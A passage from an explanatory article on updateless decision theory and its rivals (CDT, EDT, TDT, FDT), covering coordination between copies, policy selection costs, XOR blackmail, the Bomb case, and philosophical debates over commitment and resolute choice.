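An agent that buys at prices up to £2/3 behaves like a thirder, and one that stops at £1/2 behaves like a halfer, but neither has to assign a probability to its own position. Armstrong derives the results from three principles. The first is that agents can commit themselves to a future decision, unless their future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. The second is that a problem's origin doesn't matter if the agents, choices and consequences are the same. The third, needed only for the selfish cases, is that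 agents should decide alike in any two situations where their linked choices would lead to the same results. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist can object to this last principle, but defends it as something that selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

The answer can also depend on how many other people an agent includes in an average. If Beauty averages her copies' welfare with that of one bystander, she will pay at most £4/7. That limit approaches £2/3 as the population grows very large. *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* likewise recommends making the agent's preferences explicit. It suggests imagining that each copy in the green and red rooms has a tattooed number, then writing the utility function in terms of the numbered agents instead of "me".

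Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's puzzle also depends on the thirder's answer and disappears for halfers. A halfer who reaches an intersection doesn't change the probability she assigns to each complete trip, so she still values her plan at 4*p* − 3*p*². But halfers have trouble with repeated bets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a traveller who is equally likely to be on a road with one stop or a road with two, and who can't tell the stops apart. As a halfer, she would accept a bet at each stop that wins $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the two-stop road. Over the whole trip, she is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2.

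A bet can change from bad to good because an agent makes it more than once. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger who can buy a $30 ticket at each of two intersections. The car has a 50% chance of continuing at each intersection, and a ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the highway. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, since the car reaches the end only a quarter of the time. Buying at every intersection gains $5 on average, because the passenger buys a second ticket only on trips that have already passed the first exit. The passenger can't decide whether to buy from a single probability of reaching the end, because the average gain also depends on how many tickets the policy leads to in each case.

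To extend the approach from identical agents to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing in it leads the agents to decisions that make it true. Two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they both defect, and the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

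Suppose two agents are raising money for the same cause, but each has a 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5 pence more than its face value because it likes the colour. They can rely on deciding alike if the price is below £2/3, when both buy, or more than 5 pence above it, when neither does. At prices in between, an agent that believes they will decide alike buys only if it likes the colour, so the belief is false if only one of them likes it. Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as the anthropic version of UDT. He also notes that when agents want different things, the theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing the gains.

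### Two copies who must pick different letters

A single output is enough for the agents in green rooms, who all see the same thing, and for the driver, who sees the same thing at both intersections if she doesn't randomize. Dai revised UDT1.0 because of a case where the copies see different things. Omega tells you that it has copied you and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy must pick A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

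UDT1.0 receives the input "1" and must work out what returning A implies about the other copy, which runs the same program on the input "2". If returning A implies that the other copy also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, and both options are worth nothing. If returning A implies that the other copy returns B, and returning B implies that it returns A, both options are worth $10. Either way the options tie, so UDT1.0 might as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also returns A.

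A designer can make UDT1.0 succeed by building the answer into M, the part of the theory that estimates what each output implies. The program could be certain that the other copy will return B when its own input is "1", and so return A, and certain that the other copy will return A when its own input is "2", and so return B. Both copies would then win. Some UDT1.0 agents therefore succeed, but whoever designs M has to solve the coordination problem first.

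Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, first sets the input aside and lists every mapping from inputs to outputs (there are four in the letters game). For each mapping *f*, it estimates how the world programs would run if S followed *f* everywhere, and calculates the expected utility. It then applies the best mapping, *f*\*, to the actual input X and returns *f*\*(X).

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
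|---|---|---|
| **A** | **A** | $0 |
| **A** | **B** | $10 |
| **B** | **A** | $10 |
| **B** | **B** | $0 |

Ranking the mappings isn't quite enough, because two of them tie for first place. If copy 1 adopts the second row and copy 2 adopts the third, they both return A and get nothing. They need to break ties by the same rule, and that rule can't depend on their numbers. "Take the mapping that gives me A" would fail, but "take the first in alphabetical order" works. Exact copies that run the same deterministic program will automatically break the tie the same way. Separately designed agents might not, even if they share a prior and preferences.

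UDT1.1 also helps where no ties arise. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Consider a version of UDT1.0 that acts only on what it can prove. When told to press button 1, it can evaluate what would follow if everyone with that instruction obeyed, but the payoff may also depend on what someone told to press button 2 does. UDT1.1 can evaluate the mapping "press whichever button the experimenter names" and prove that it yields $500.

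UDT1.0 doesn't need this help, however, if the players have the same input. It can solve a game in which both players win $100 if they both press button 1 and $200 if they both press button 2, just as it solves the giving game against a copy.

### A game among possible selves

One can treat an agent as several players, or selves, one for each observation it might make. If these selves update, their interests can diverge, because each cares only about the worlds consistent with its observation. In counterfactual mugging, the self that sees heads wants to keep the $100, while the self that sees tails wants the heads self to pay. If the selves are updateless, they all judge by the prior, so they are playing a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same amount.

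The best combination of choices in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, because if a player could do better by changing only its own choice, everyone would be better off, and the combination wouldn't have been the best. But the game can also have worse equilibria. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a person makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times, but if the person's two selves each expect the other to go left, neither can do better by switching alone.

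*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a 2018 post, argues that in any game where the players share a utility function, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use UDT, and doing so gives them the highest expected utility they can get. Its conclusion that a player can simply use UDT unilaterally is too hasty, because a player who does its part in the best equilibrium gains nothing if the others are following a worse one. When two equilibria tie, as in the letters game, the players also have to settle on the same one.

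*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members all use the same strategy. In its simplest example, two identical self-driving taxis can each serve people who need to go home or people who need to go to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each taxi chooses the work group with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 when *p* is 1/2. Neither taxi can raise this by acting differently on its own, because the other is still equally likely to serve either group.

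The coin toss is the best common strategy only because nothing distinguishes the taxis. Painting a 1 on one and a 2 on the other would turn this into the letters game. Both could then follow the policy "go home if your number is 1 and to work if it is 2", which earns 2. Agents with the same policy can act differently, and here the policy is valuable because they do. Emmons and colleagues make a related point about players who choose plans before knowing their roles. If every player is equally likely to end up in every situation, the game of choosing plans is symmetric even if the roles are very different.

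Their main theorem is that in a symmetric common-payoff game, a common strategy is a Nash equilibrium if it is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would raise the payoff. No single player can then gain by changing their own strategy, even by a large amount. A team that improves its common strategy step by step will therefore stop where no member can do better alone, but it may not have found the best common strategy.

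An equilibrium doesn't even have to be locally optimal. In another version of the taxi game, both groups are large and need both taxis, so the team gets 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 if they don't. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, and it earns 0.5 on average. Any shared bias towards one destination would earn more, and the team would get 1 if both taxis always drove people home.

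Taking different roles can also be too risky to attempt when agents have no labels to tell them apart. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* with probability 9/10, exactly one would choose *b* only about 39% of the time. Their best common strategy is to always choose *a*.

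### The cost of comparing every policy

UDT1.1 finds the best policy by comparing all of them, which is easy with four policies but soon becomes impossible. Consider an agent that makes *n* choices between two actions and receives one of two observations between each choice and the next. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 histories when it acts. A policy assigns one of two actions to each history, so there are 2^(2^*n* − 1) policies.

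| Number of choices | Possible histories | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10^307 |

The number of policies to check is double exponential in the length of the history, and evaluating each one takes further work. No shortcut will work in every environment. Since predictors may respond to an agent's entire policy, for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards it and punishes all others. In such an environment, testing a policy similar to the rewarded one doesn't show the agent that it is close. Even describing an environment can take a double exponential amount of information, because what happens after each history may depend on everything the agent would have done elsewhere.

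UDT1.1 avoids this difficulty in theory by assuming that the prior already contains all the relevant information. Any version that a computer could run has to be limited to a class of environments where the agent can learn which predictors exist and how they respond. In a suitable class, something closer to UDT1.0 might be good enough. It would improve one response at a time, judging each change by its effect across all the possible worlds, until no single change helped. Such an agent could pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, but it could miss a better policy that required changing its responses to several observations at once.

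## How does it differ from other decision theories?

Decision theories differ in what they rank, whether they judge options by updated probabilities or by the agent's prior, and what they count as depending on the agent's choice. UDT1.0 ranks the possible outputs for one input, while UDT1.1 ranks whole policies. CDT counts only what the choice causes as depending on it, and EDT counts everything the choice is evidence for. The other theories in the table count logical dependence, which links decisions that come from the same or related reasoning, even if neither affects the other.

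| Theory | What it ranks | Probabilities | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Actions | Updated | Causal |
| **EDT** | Actions | Updated | Evidential |
| **TDT** | Actions, as outputs of a computation | Updated | Logical |
| **FDT** | Outputs for the current observation, or policies | Prior | Logical |
| **UDT1.0** | Outputs for the current observation | Prior | Logical |
| **UDT1.1** | Policies | Prior | Logical |

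FDT has two entries under "What it ranks" because its published formula differs from the version its authors prefer. Some researchers would change its other entries too.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had mentioned timeless decision theory (TDT) before Dai published UDT, but hadn't explained it. He outlined it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), within a week of Dai's post.

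Yudkowsky gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state each one started in. Under an ordinary causal graph, which links events to their physical causes, you should learn nothing new about one calculator from seeing the other's display. But if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you conclude that the one on Venus does too, because you already knew all the relevant physical facts and were only missing the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result, with arrows to both displays.

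A TDT agent has a node like this for the output of its own decision process. Arrows run from it to the agent's action and to anything else that depends on the output, such as a copy's action or a predictor's forecast. The agent takes the rest of what it knows as given, including the initial state of its own reasoning. It then sets the node to each possible action, recalculates everything downstream and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In the giving game against a copy, setting the node to "give" makes both players give, so the agent gives.

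Unlike an EDT agent, a TDT agent already takes its own initial state into account, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what shaped that state, such as its upbringing.

Unlike UDT, TDT updates on what the agent has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss doesn't depend on anything the agent computes. Once a TDT agent learns that the coin landed heads, nothing it decides can change that, so it refuses to pay, even though before the toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

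Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, even though the hitchhiker knows it is already in town when it decides whether to pay. This seems to work because the rescue is downstream of the node. The driver's forecast depended on the output of the agent's reasoning, so when the agent sets that output to "don't pay" and recalculates, it concludes that it would still be in the desert.

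According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, TDT is suited to problems where the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to what it actually observes. Updateless theories can also handle problems where the payoff depends on how the agent would have responded to a different observation, as in counterfactual mugging.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, in a paper that compares it with CDT and EDT. FDT keeps TDT's idea of a node for the agent's output but treats observations differently. Let *x* be the agent's observation, *P* its probabilities, and *G* its graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and recalculates everything downstream. A CDT agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

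E[V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*],

where V is utility. An FDT agent maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

The CDT agent conditions on its observation *x*. The FDT formula uses *x* only to identify the variable that the agent sets, which is its output for that observation. UDT1.0 uses its input X in the same way.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, tests this difference. The agent can now see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The prediction is limited to that case because, if the predictor had to forecast what the agent would do in general, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box only when the million was missing.

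Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 for two boxes with $1,000,000 for one, so they take both. An FDT agent compares what each response to a full box would earn on average, calculated as if it had not yet looked. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty, one-boxing on seeing the million earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Two-boxing earns 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the FDT agent takes only the million.

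Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In their version, being left in the desert costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000, the ride costs $1,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one that wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 to agents who will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Some philosophers would nonetheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

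FDT doesn't count every correlation as dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking is harmless. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and survival at 1,000,000. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. FDT treats a predictor's forecast as dependent on the agent's decision because the predictor works out what the agent will decide, but the cancer develops without any model of the agent's reasoning.

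Defenders of EDT reply that an agent aware of its own desires already has the evidence that smoking would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the smoking lesion problem is confused, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers replace it with cases where self-knowledge doesn't help EDT.

### XOR blackmail

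XOR blackmail is one of those cases ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true). An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites. A predictor, who is honest and never wrong, finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of these statements holds:

- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent won't pay on receiving the letter.

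The predictor explains all this in the letter. Suppose termites would cost the agent 10,000, their prior probability is 1%, and the predictor asks for 100.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on receiving the letter** | Letter arrives: −100 | No letter: −10,000 | −199 |
| **Refuse on receiving the letter** | No letter: 0 | Letter arrives: −10,000 | −100 |

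An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and the agent loses 100, while refusing means that there are termites and it loses 10,000. But the agent's policy only affects when the letter comes. The house has termites 1% of the time under either policy, so an agent that refuses loses 100 on average. An agent that pays also hands over 100 in the other 99% of cases, which raises its average loss to 199. FDT and UDT refuse because refusing has the smaller average loss, while CDT refuses because paying can't remove termites.

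The original version, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, has higher stakes. An AI that trades stocks believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the AI asks it for $100 million. An AI that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

CDT does worse when the predictor makes a real threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if it predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, because $1,000 is the smaller loss, so the blackmailer targets them. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program.

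Whether an FDT agent should refuse to pay depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent should refuse when *e* is below 0.1% and pay when it is above.

The next table compares the theories' recommendations. In every problem except the closed-box Newcomb and the giving game, the agent chooses after seeing the million, reaching town, receiving the letter or learning that the coin landed heads.

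| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb, closed box** | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| **Newcomb, transparent boxes** | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| **Giving game against a copy** | Keep | Give | Give | Give |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
| **XOR blackmail** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

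The answer given for TDT in the transparent Newcomb problem assumes that TDT treats the full box as it treats the hitchhiker's rescue. FDT and UDT share a column because they give the same answers to all of these problems. The letters game would separate them, depending on which versions are compared. FDT's published formula selects an output for the current observation, as UDT1.0 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks policies, as UDT1.1 does.

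### Disagreements about FDT

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls FDT a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT, but other researchers use the name differently. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, and the funding organization Open Philanthropy. Joe Carlsmith had been thinking of FDT as roughly an updateless version of CDT. Abram Demski called it a framework that may or may not be updateless, and said that FDT with updating is basically TDT. Bensinger replied that the name was supposed to cover only theories like UDT, whether they use causal-style graphs or conditional probabilities. Scott Garrabrant thought the paper was mostly about getting philosophers to identify with their algorithm instead of their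 body.

Dai disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about using graphs. Their agent sets a node in a graph, much as a CDT agent does. Dai wanted the agent to condition on a mathematical statement of the form "this program returns Y", much as an EDT agent conditions on its acts, using probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about mathematics. Soares says in Bensinger's post that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Dai thought conditioning was simpler and more elegant, and knew of no compelling argument for the causal approach, but acknowledged that conditioning had unsolved problems too.

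Both approaches are incomplete. Dai's agent has to condition on false statements about its own output, and Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement. But they don't know how an agent could work out the graph, so they take it as given in their formula. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) notes that TDT, FDT and UDT can all use conditional probabilities, so "Logical" in the first table covers both methods.

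Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) rarely lead to different choices once an agent stops updating. In XOR blackmail, for example, an evidential agent that judged policies by its prior would get an average of −199 for paying and −100 for refusing, so it would refuse. Garrabrant said that updateless versions of CDT and EDT disagree only when an agent has somewhat strange beliefs, at least if both identify with their algorithm. But he added that every real agent has strange beliefs.

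### Which part of the theory does what

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the parts more systematically. They pair each ordinary variable in a causal graph with a "mechanism" variable that determines how the ordinary one behaves. The mechanism for an agent's action is its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy affects both the action and the prediction. CDT sets the action, which cuts it off from the policy, so the prediction stays the same. EDT conditions on the action, which is evidence about the policy and therefore about the prediction. FDT sets the policy itself, which changes both the action and the prediction.

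MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless theory as one that chooses a policy without conditioning on observations. Each of the three kinds of dependence can be used with or without updating, which gives six theories.

| Dependence | Updates? | Newcomb, closed box | Newcomb, transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Yes (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
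| **Causal** | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Evidential** | Yes (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Evidential** | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Logical** | Yes | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Logical** | No (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's policy, so the policy physically causes the forecast. The agent still defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, since changing its own policy has no physical effect on the copy's. An FDT agent treats both policies as results of the same program, so it can't change one without changing the other.

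The updating logical theory recommends taking both transparent boxes because it holds the agent's observation fixed. TDT, as Yudkowsky outlined it, apparently recalculates observations that depend on the agent's output. So Demski's description of TDT as FDT with updating is only roughly right.

MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses policies but still conditions on what it sees won't necessarily act as it would have committed itself to act. Suppose an agent sees the million in the transparent box and compares two policies, "take one box if it is full" and "take both if it is full". If it conditions on the box being full, the policies are worth $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, the same as the two actions. The same happens in counterfactual mugging, the example Demski gave when Carlsmith asked how choosing policies while still updating differs from being updateless. MacDermott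 and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing policies would change what an updating agent does.

Conversely, UDT1.0 pays Omega without comparing whole policies, because it judges its output by the prior.

The theories also differ in what an agent has to know to apply them. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an EDT agent could learn what it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A CDT agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns actions in a way no predictor could foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign policies instead. Nobody knows of an equivalent procedure for FDT, because no experiment can make a program return something other than what it returns. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both because of this difficulty and because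 the two seem to disagree only on disputed problems like the smoking lesion.

They also point out that being updateless makes no difference when copies play a game in which nobody observes anything before choosing. In the giving game, for example, both players have only their prior, so an agent that would update has nothing to update on. CDT agents keep whether or not they are updateless, and agents that recognize evidential or logical dependence between the copies' decisions give in either case. The copies therefore cooperate because of the link between their decisions.

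In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Dai considers two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Under ordinary updating, seeing the move removes any correlation between the two decisions. A UDT agent doesn't update on the move, so it preserves the correlation.

Suppose two copies play the giving game this way, and each is equally likely to go first. If the second player is an EDT agent and sees that the first gave, it keeps, because keeping earns it 3 and giving earns it 2. The first player foresees this, so it expects −1 from giving and 0 from keeping. It keeps too, and both get nothing. The best policy according to the prior is to give when going first and, when going second, to give if the first player gave. This earns each player 2. Giving when first but keeping when second would average only 1, from −1 in one role and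 3 in the other.

Here the copies need both logical dependence and updatelessness. Without logical dependence, a copy has no reason to think that the other has the same policy. If the copies update, they abandon the policy as soon as they learn their roles. The shared rule also has to be a policy rather than a single action, because each copy's action depends on its role and on what the other copy did.

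## Is it rational to follow a policy when it costs you?

When two copies play the giving game in turn, the best policy requires the second player to return a gift it has already received. Paying Omega in counterfactual mugging is harder to justify, because the agent gives up $100 for a reward it could have received only if the coin had landed the other way. If agents drop a policy whenever following it makes them worse off, they can't share any rule that calls for a sacrifice.

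The case against paying is that you care only about your own money, and nothing you do now can get you the $10,000. You know that the coin landed heads and that you will never meet Omega again. You can agree that it was good to be an agent who would pay and still see no reason to pay now. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, looks for reasons to act as UDT prescribes, but grants that doing so is, to a first approximation, bad from the agent's current perspective.

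### Bomb and blackmail

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which following the policy means losing your life rather than $100. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She also wrote you a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

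CDT and EDT agents take the right box and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, because if its decision procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would have been no bomb. UDT gives the same answer. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing *L* dollars, a disposition to take the left box even when you see a bomb costs *L*/10^24 dollars on average, while a disposition to take the right box costs $100. By the prior, left is better unless *L* is more than 10^26.

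MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one with the highest utility. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

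In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Demski answers that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. In Bomb, on that account, agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, so taking it is the best policy under the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, the agent who burns made an excellent bet and lost. But unlike a gambler who has seen the result, the agent looking at the bomb can still back out by paying $100, and live.

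*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by pointing out that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This explains why agents who would take the left box so rarely see a bomb, but it is a weaker reason for an agent who does see one to take that box.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses blackmail to make a similar complaint. Someone threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and you are certain you will never face this situation again. FDT agents refuse because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that the example isn't much of an objection, because neither side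 can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

MacAskill also asks why the prior should be the standard. Suppose you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that judging by the prior would have you choose avocado. Demski replies that this confuses an action with a policy, which seems right. If the prior probability that you prefer avocado is 60%, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is your favourite and 0 otherwise, then always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer has an expected value of 1. A UDT agent follows the second policy and so chooses hummus.

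Updateless decision theory picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, but an agent who has seen the bomb can still ask why it should judge policies by that prior.

### Binding yourself beforehand

An obvious answer is that you would have wanted to commit yourself to the policy. Before the predictor examined you, you would probably have accepted a one in a trillion trillion risk of death to save $100, since people run much larger risks for less. Both sides can agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, but they disagree about what an agent who didn't commit should do.

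In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) study agents who end up badly off after a series of choices that each seem sensible. Meacham (2010) discusses one of their cases in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost 1.

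Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the power to bind oneself can be extremely useful, but that an agent who lacks it isn't irrational. They reject a further norm for whole sequences of choices, because people make decisions one at a time, and if each decision is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism. By this reasoning, wishing you had bound yourself to pay Omega shows that commitments are valuable, but not that you should pay if you never made one.

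In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that even an agent who has bound itself to pay doesn't decide to pay. Binding turns your future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without weighing its options. So a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it could never rationally decide to.

Meacham is less willing to excuse the standard theories. Eve's choices are no less disastrous just because she would have been fine in a different situation, where she could bind herself. The excuse would work if every theory led her to disaster, but some don't. Meacham describes one, cohesive decision theory, that is very close to UDT. It tells agents to perform the act they would have bound themselves to, judged by their initial probabilities.

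In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different view, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. On this view, it is rational to keep a commitment, whereas Schwarz allows only that it can be rational to make one. But resolute choice requires an actual plan, and if Omega takes you by surprise, you have no earlier plan to keep. Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory requires neither an earlier plan nor willpower, so it applies in that case too.

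Meacham considers the complaint that an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its current probabilities, not its initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current probabilities, the complaint is circular. Meacham thinks we should accept a version of cohesive decision theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That test is fair, but by that test the Bomb case counts against such theories, just as the case of Eve's apple counts against the standard ones.

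A July 2026 proposal on LessWrong drops the claim that the costly act is rational and treats UDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. An agent commits as early as possible to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, then acts out of loyalty to its past self. In Bomb, such an agent takes the left box even though it knows that doing so is bad for it. Whether a person could keep the commitment when facing a bomb is a question for psychology. The duty depends on having made the commitment, so the proposal gives an agent that hasn't made it no reason to follow the policy.

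MacAskill's preferred alternative, Global CDT, also separates the act from the agent. It uses causal expected utility to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. It can then be right to have a character that leads you to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, for instance because other people can tell what you are like, even though the right act is to defect.

### Four reasons to act like a UDT agent

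Stastny separates four reasons for acting as UDT prescribes, and they don't all apply to the same cases. One is the commitment just described. An agent that follows some theory X realizes it will face problems it can't foresee, so it commits to doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to. Stastny calls the result "Son of X".

When an agent rewrites itself, the decision theory it adopts depends on the one it started with. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent changed itself. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the change can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT may pay, because the change is evidence of what Omega predicted. So a CDT agent that rewrites itself doesn't become a UDT agent. Meacham makes the same point with a predictor who examines the agent's prospects before it is born. A CDT agent can't influence that prediction, so it still takes both boxes even if it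 can bind itself.

An agent might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails, perhaps because it thinks that world exists. Paying Omega is then like spending $100 so that someone it cares about gets $10,000. This is a reason to pay for an EDT or TDT agent that has never modified itself, but not for an orthodox CDT agent, because paying in one world has no causal effect on the other. The argument also requires the other world to be possible. If Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent who knows the digit knows that the other outcome was impossible. Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds.

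The agent could also suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, even a CDT agent then has a reason to pay. But if the suspicion is right, Omega isn't entirely honest, because it tells the simulation that the coin landed heads. Omega might also simulate a version of the agent with different goals. For example, the simulation might want staplers while the real agent wants paperclips. The two would then have no reason to help each other.

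In Bomb, this suspicion supports taking whichever box you are already disposed to take. Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb and cares about the real agent. If you expect to take the right box, you should think you are about as likely to be the real agent as the simulation, and saving $100 isn't worth a 50% risk of death. But if you expect to take the left box, you should be almost certain that you are the simulation, because the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb, so taking the left box is better. MacAskill rules out this reasoning by stipulating that you know what will happen.

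Finally, an agent may come to UDT by rejecting the alternatives. It might reject CDT for taking both boxes, EDT for paying in XOR blackmail, and updating because assigning probabilities to one's own position causes problems. Stastny thinks most of the argument for UDT comes from this last problem, which appeared earlier in the green and red rooms. But an agent that rejects the alternatives still has to decide which prior to use, and whether that prior should give any weight to things it knows to be impossible.

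| Reason for paying Omega | Applies to an agent that had no chance to commit? | Applies if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent now knows? |
|---|---|---|
| **An earlier commitment** | No | Only if the agent made it before learning the digit |
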